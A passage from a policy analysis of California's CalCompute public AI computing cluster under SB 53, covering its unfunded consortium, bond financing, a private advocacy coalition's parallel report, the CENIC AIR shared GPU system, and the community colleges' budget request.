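A grant from the bond also might not activate section 11546.8. The June version appropriated the bond money for the purposes of the bond act, whereas subdivision (k) calls for an appropriation for the purposes of the CalCompute section. UC could perhaps use a grant to build a cluster that did everything CalCompute is meant to do, without the consortium ever meeting. The cluster would then not be subject to the statute's requirements on ownership and the public sector workforce.

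No bond money will be available unless voters approve the measure in March 2028, 14 months after the framework report's due date. The Senate Appropriations Committee, as cited by the Assembly Committee on Health, estimated that repaying $12 billion over 30 years at 4.25 percent would cost $21.5 billion, or about $1.79 for every dollar borrowed. That may be reasonable for a building that lasts several decades, but if GPUs last five years, the state would still be paying for them long after they were gone. The bond therefore suits the building and its power supply much better than the chips.

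## What had happened by December 2026

By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the framework report was due, there was no public sign that the consortium had any members. Without an appropriation, nobody had a duty to appoint them. A private group had set out to write its own report, and California's colleges were expanding a shared computing system that already does part of what CalCompute is meant to do under the statute.

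### No members, no meetings, no report

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, a year before the report was due. In March the UC CalCompute Coalition, a private advocacy group, listed the appropriation as "pending". In May it wrote that the consortium still had no members. The group wants the state to fill the seats, so it would have had good reason to announce an appointment.

Web searches turn up no GovOps page about the consortium, no later appointments and no meetings. California's open meeting law generally requires state bodies to post notice online at least ten days before they meet, so a working consortium would probably have posted notices.

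The state also keeps a public register of the reports that agencies owe the Legislature. The entry for this one, the Legislative Data Center's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, lists GovOps as the responsible agency. On August 7, 2026, its filing date, title and link fields were still empty. The entry omits the funding condition, so a reader would take this for an ordinary pending report. The California State Assembly's *Record of State and Local Agency Reports* (2026), which covers July, lists nothing from GovOps itself. GovOps could in theory have filed something in the autumn, but only if the consortium had first been formed and done its work.

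A web search also found no 2026 bill to move the deadline. The next Legislature convenes on December 7, and the state constitution normally bars both houses from acting on a new bill, other than the budget bill, for 30 days. The deadline will therefore almost certainly pass unchanged.

The delay may also affect who designs the cluster. Newsom leaves office on January 4, 2027. If the money comes after that, a Secretary serving under the next governor will choose eight of the 14 members.

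### The coalition's own report

The UC CalCompute Coalition describes itself as "an independent, community-led effort". It is independent of the state, but its partners include Encode, which sponsored SB 53, and the Economic Security Project, whose California affiliate also sponsored the bill.

The coalition is taking applications for all 14 seats and plans to propose candidates to the Secretary, the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee. Section 11546.8 gives the coalition no role in the appointments, so all three are free to ignore its list.

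It is also campaigning for the appropriation, partly through opinion articles. In one, the UC CalCompute Coalition argues that the 2026 Iran conflict made commercial data centres military targets and so strengthened the case for CalCompute. But an enemy could also attack a public data centre. Another article presents CalCompute as the solution for Los Angeles agencies that cannot see each other's records on veterans in the courts. That problem probably has more to do with incompatible software and privacy rules than with a shortage of GPUs.

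The UC CalCompute Coalition's third activity is research for its own framework report. In May 2026 its *Research* page listed all seven of the statute's elements as "Research in progress". The group also appealed for donations that year on Manifund, a crowdfunding website, under the confusing name CalCompute. It asked for about $3,700 for language-model tools to summarise documents, test its claims and restructure its prose. It asked for another $10,000 to rent computing power for experiments, such as reproducing published results and testing how well downloadable models resist misuse.

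Together the two sums come to about half a percent of the $2.5 million GovOps estimated the official report would cost. Neither sum includes pay for the people doing the work, so the real difference in cost is smaller. It is unclear whether the appeal raised any money.

The coalition set itself a deadline for each phase of the work:

| Phase | Target | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|
| Existing infrastructure, cost and funding | September 2026 | None found |
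| Governance and terms of use | October 2026 | None found |
| Workforce and partnerships | December 2026 | Target not yet past |
| Final report | January 1, 2027 | Target not yet past |

The group promised to publish a progress report for every phase, and web searches turn up none. It may have finished the first two phases without publishing anything, but there is no evidence that it met either deadline.

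In its Manifund appeal, the coalition acknowledges that it is not a government agency, but also writes that "our report is due to the California legislature" and that it has "the mandate" to change the field. It has no such mandate, because SB 53 assigns the report to the consortium and GovOps. Like anyone else, the coalition can send legislators a document with the same seven headings, but GovOps would still have to submit its own report if the section became operative. The labour and consumer representatives whom the statute requires would have had no guaranteed say in the coalition's version.

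A careful private report could still save the consortium time. The coalition plans to calculate when owning machines becomes cheaper than renting them, a comparison the statute does not require. But the coalition may hope to help run the cluster. In the appeal, it asks what "our relationship to the UC system" will be, and how it could keep the project going "once we are allocated resources".

### CENIC AIR

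The colleges' shared computing system is called CENIC AIR. CENIC, the Corporation for Education Network Initiatives in California, is a nonprofit that runs a high-speed network for the state's schools, colleges and universities. It operates the system with the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC), part of UC San Diego. According to *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms* (Bruch, 2026), the system had 1,044 GPUs in March 2026, at more than 20 campuses of UC, California State University (CSU) and the community colleges. Bruch works for SDSC, which has an interest in presenting the system well.

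A college that joins buys its own machines and installs them in its own data centre. CENIC and SDSC run them remotely, along with every other member's machines, and handle security and user support, so the college doesn't have to hire specialists to operate its part of the system.

Frank Würthwein, SDSC's director, says a shared team is needed because only 14 of California's more than 400 accredited colleges and universities are research-intensive universities that might afford their own administrators, security staff and user support. For a college with a few dozen GPUs, its own team could easily cost more than the machines. Sharing a team also eases the difficulty Lockwood raised about staffing government computing, because the state has to find the experts only once.

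The San Diego Community College District was the first community college district to connect. CENIC traces the decision to its 2024 conference, where the district's technology chief, Peter Maharaj, learned about the system and federal grants for campus networks. The Los Angeles district then began planning to join. Together, the two districts have 13 colleges and about a third of a million students and employees. None of this depended on SB 53, which Wiener introduced after the conference.

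CENIC AIR has about as many chips as the smaller cluster in the cost illustration above, but its GPUs are spread over so many campuses that they average at most about 50 per campus. Machines that far apart cannot exchange data quickly enough to train one large model efficiently. They suit coursework and small research jobs, which is much of what Davies and Vipra's interviewees said researchers wanted. Bruch does not name the chip models either, and an old GPU may have a small fraction of a new one's computing power.

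### The $21 million request

The community colleges now want all 116 of their campuses to have access. In California Community Colleges' *The Future of Learning and Generative Artificial Intelligence Budget Request*, the system asks the state for a one-time $9 million and another $12 million every year, starting in 2027–28. The widely reported $21 million therefore covers only the first year, and five years would cost $69 million. The money would come from the part of the General Fund that Proposition 98, a constitutional funding guarantee, reserves for schools and community colleges.

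The $9 million would buy hardware for inference, or running finished models rather than training new ones. That is enough for about 180 GPUs at the $50,000 per GPU assumed earlier. The yearly $12 million is high for that much equipment because it would also cover engineering, technical training and connecting the system to the colleges' other software.

The colleges say they could run AI "at a fraction of the cost of commercial solutions" but give no figures. For a rough comparison, UC's contract with OpenAI required it to pay at least $10 per user per month for ChatGPT, according to a CalMatters report republished by inewsource. At that price, accounts for the community colleges' 2.2 million students would cost $264 million a year, 22 times the $12 million. This comparison is much too generous to the colleges' plan, because they would not have to buy an account for every student, and 180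 GPUs could not give 2.2 million people the service that ChatGPT does. The colleges' claim is plausible for limited uses such as a tutoring tool, but they have not yet shown that it is true.

Their other main argument is privacy. CSU's contract forbids OpenAI from training its models on student data, but Craig Hayward, who advises the community colleges on AI, still worries that the data could leak. Whalen (2026) reports in *Why are California universities building data centers?* that Hayward believes in-house tools would give colleges "end-to-end control". Such tools would also make the colleges and their partners responsible for keeping intruders out.

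The request is a small part of California Community Colleges' *Leading California's Future*, which seeks $351.5 million in one-time money and $298.2 million a year. The new governor must propose a budget by January 10, and the Legislature has until mid-June to pass one. Even if legislators approve the AI money, it would probably not meet CalCompute's funding condition.

UC's plans are less definite. In November it was considering its own AI system but had not formally proposed one. CSU described its talks with UC and the community colleges as "initial conversations". On November 19 UC announced another deal to give students ChatGPT, although a spokesperson told CalMatters that the purchase terms were not final. All three systems still rely on commercial AI.

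### How close these come to CalCompute

The table compares CENIC AIR and the proposed expansion with the statute's main requirements. UC's plans are too vague to include.

| Section 11546.8 | CENIC AIR, March 2026 | Community colleges' expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Fully owned and hosted platform | Mostly met: colleges own and house the machines | Probably met, but the request names no owner for the new hardware |
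| Staff to operate and maintain it | Met by CENIC and SDSC | Met if the state pays the yearly $12 million |
| Staff to train and support users | Support met, training unclear | Met on paper |
| Research that benefits the public | Partly met, alongside teaching | Weak: mainly teaching and administration |
| Wider access to computing | Partly met: member campuses | Partly met: all 116 community colleges |
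| UC as host, if possible | Partly met: SDSC helps run it, but many campuses host machines | The same |

The ownership entry depends on how one reads the statute. "Fully owned" could mean that one public body owns the entire platform, in which case CENIC AIR would not qualify because it has many owners. But if the aim is to avoid dependence on rented capacity, CENIC AIR serves it well, while UC's ChatGPT licences do not serve it at all because OpenAI controls both the model and the machines.

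Access is a bigger gap, because neither Bruch nor CENIC describes a way for a startup or an independent nonprofit to get time on the system. Companies can take part through research partnerships, as in a project at Iron Horse Vineyards near Sebastopol, where academics and students use sensors and drones to monitor crops. A founder with no university partner apparently could not use the system. That falls short of what the sponsors promised, though it would not disqualify CENIC AIR under the statute.

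If the consortium ever meets, it will have to include CENIC AIR in its survey of existing infrastructure. It could then recommend expanding that system instead of building a new one. The state would still lack a large group of GPUs in one place, for jobs that a scattered network handles badly, and a fair way to admit users from outside the colleges. A proposal to fill only those two gaps would probably cost less than a new platform, and legislators might find it easier to fund.

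### Who has judged the progress so far

No researcher, official or news outlet appears to have published an independent assessment of CalCompute's progress since the signing. Most available commentary comes from people who want the cluster or might use it.

In April 2026 the Economic Security Project's *AI & Affordability in California* urged the state to "fully fund CalCompute" for small businesses, public agencies, researchers and startups. The organisation named no amount and did not discuss the missing appointments. As a partner of the coalition, it is an advocate for CalCompute.

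The most substantial press coverage was Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure*, which appeared about two weeks after the signing. It reported prematurely that the state had "launched an initiative". The researchers it interviewed discussed the need for public computing, and several work for institutions that could benefit from such computing. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said that even the best-equipped universities typically have only a few hundred advanced GPUs.

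EleutherAI, a nonprofit run by Stella Biderman, relies on grants and donated cloud services. It built models from scratch to study how to keep a model from giving instructions for biological weapons, because commercial developers do not open their most advanced models to that kind of experiment. A public cluster could support this kind of safety research without the developers' cooperation.

Hanna Hajishirzi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who also works with the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, said most federal supercomputers are not optimised for advanced AI work. She favoured building new public infrastructure but thought governments would probably have to subsidise commercial providers as well. The statute would let the consortium recommend both.
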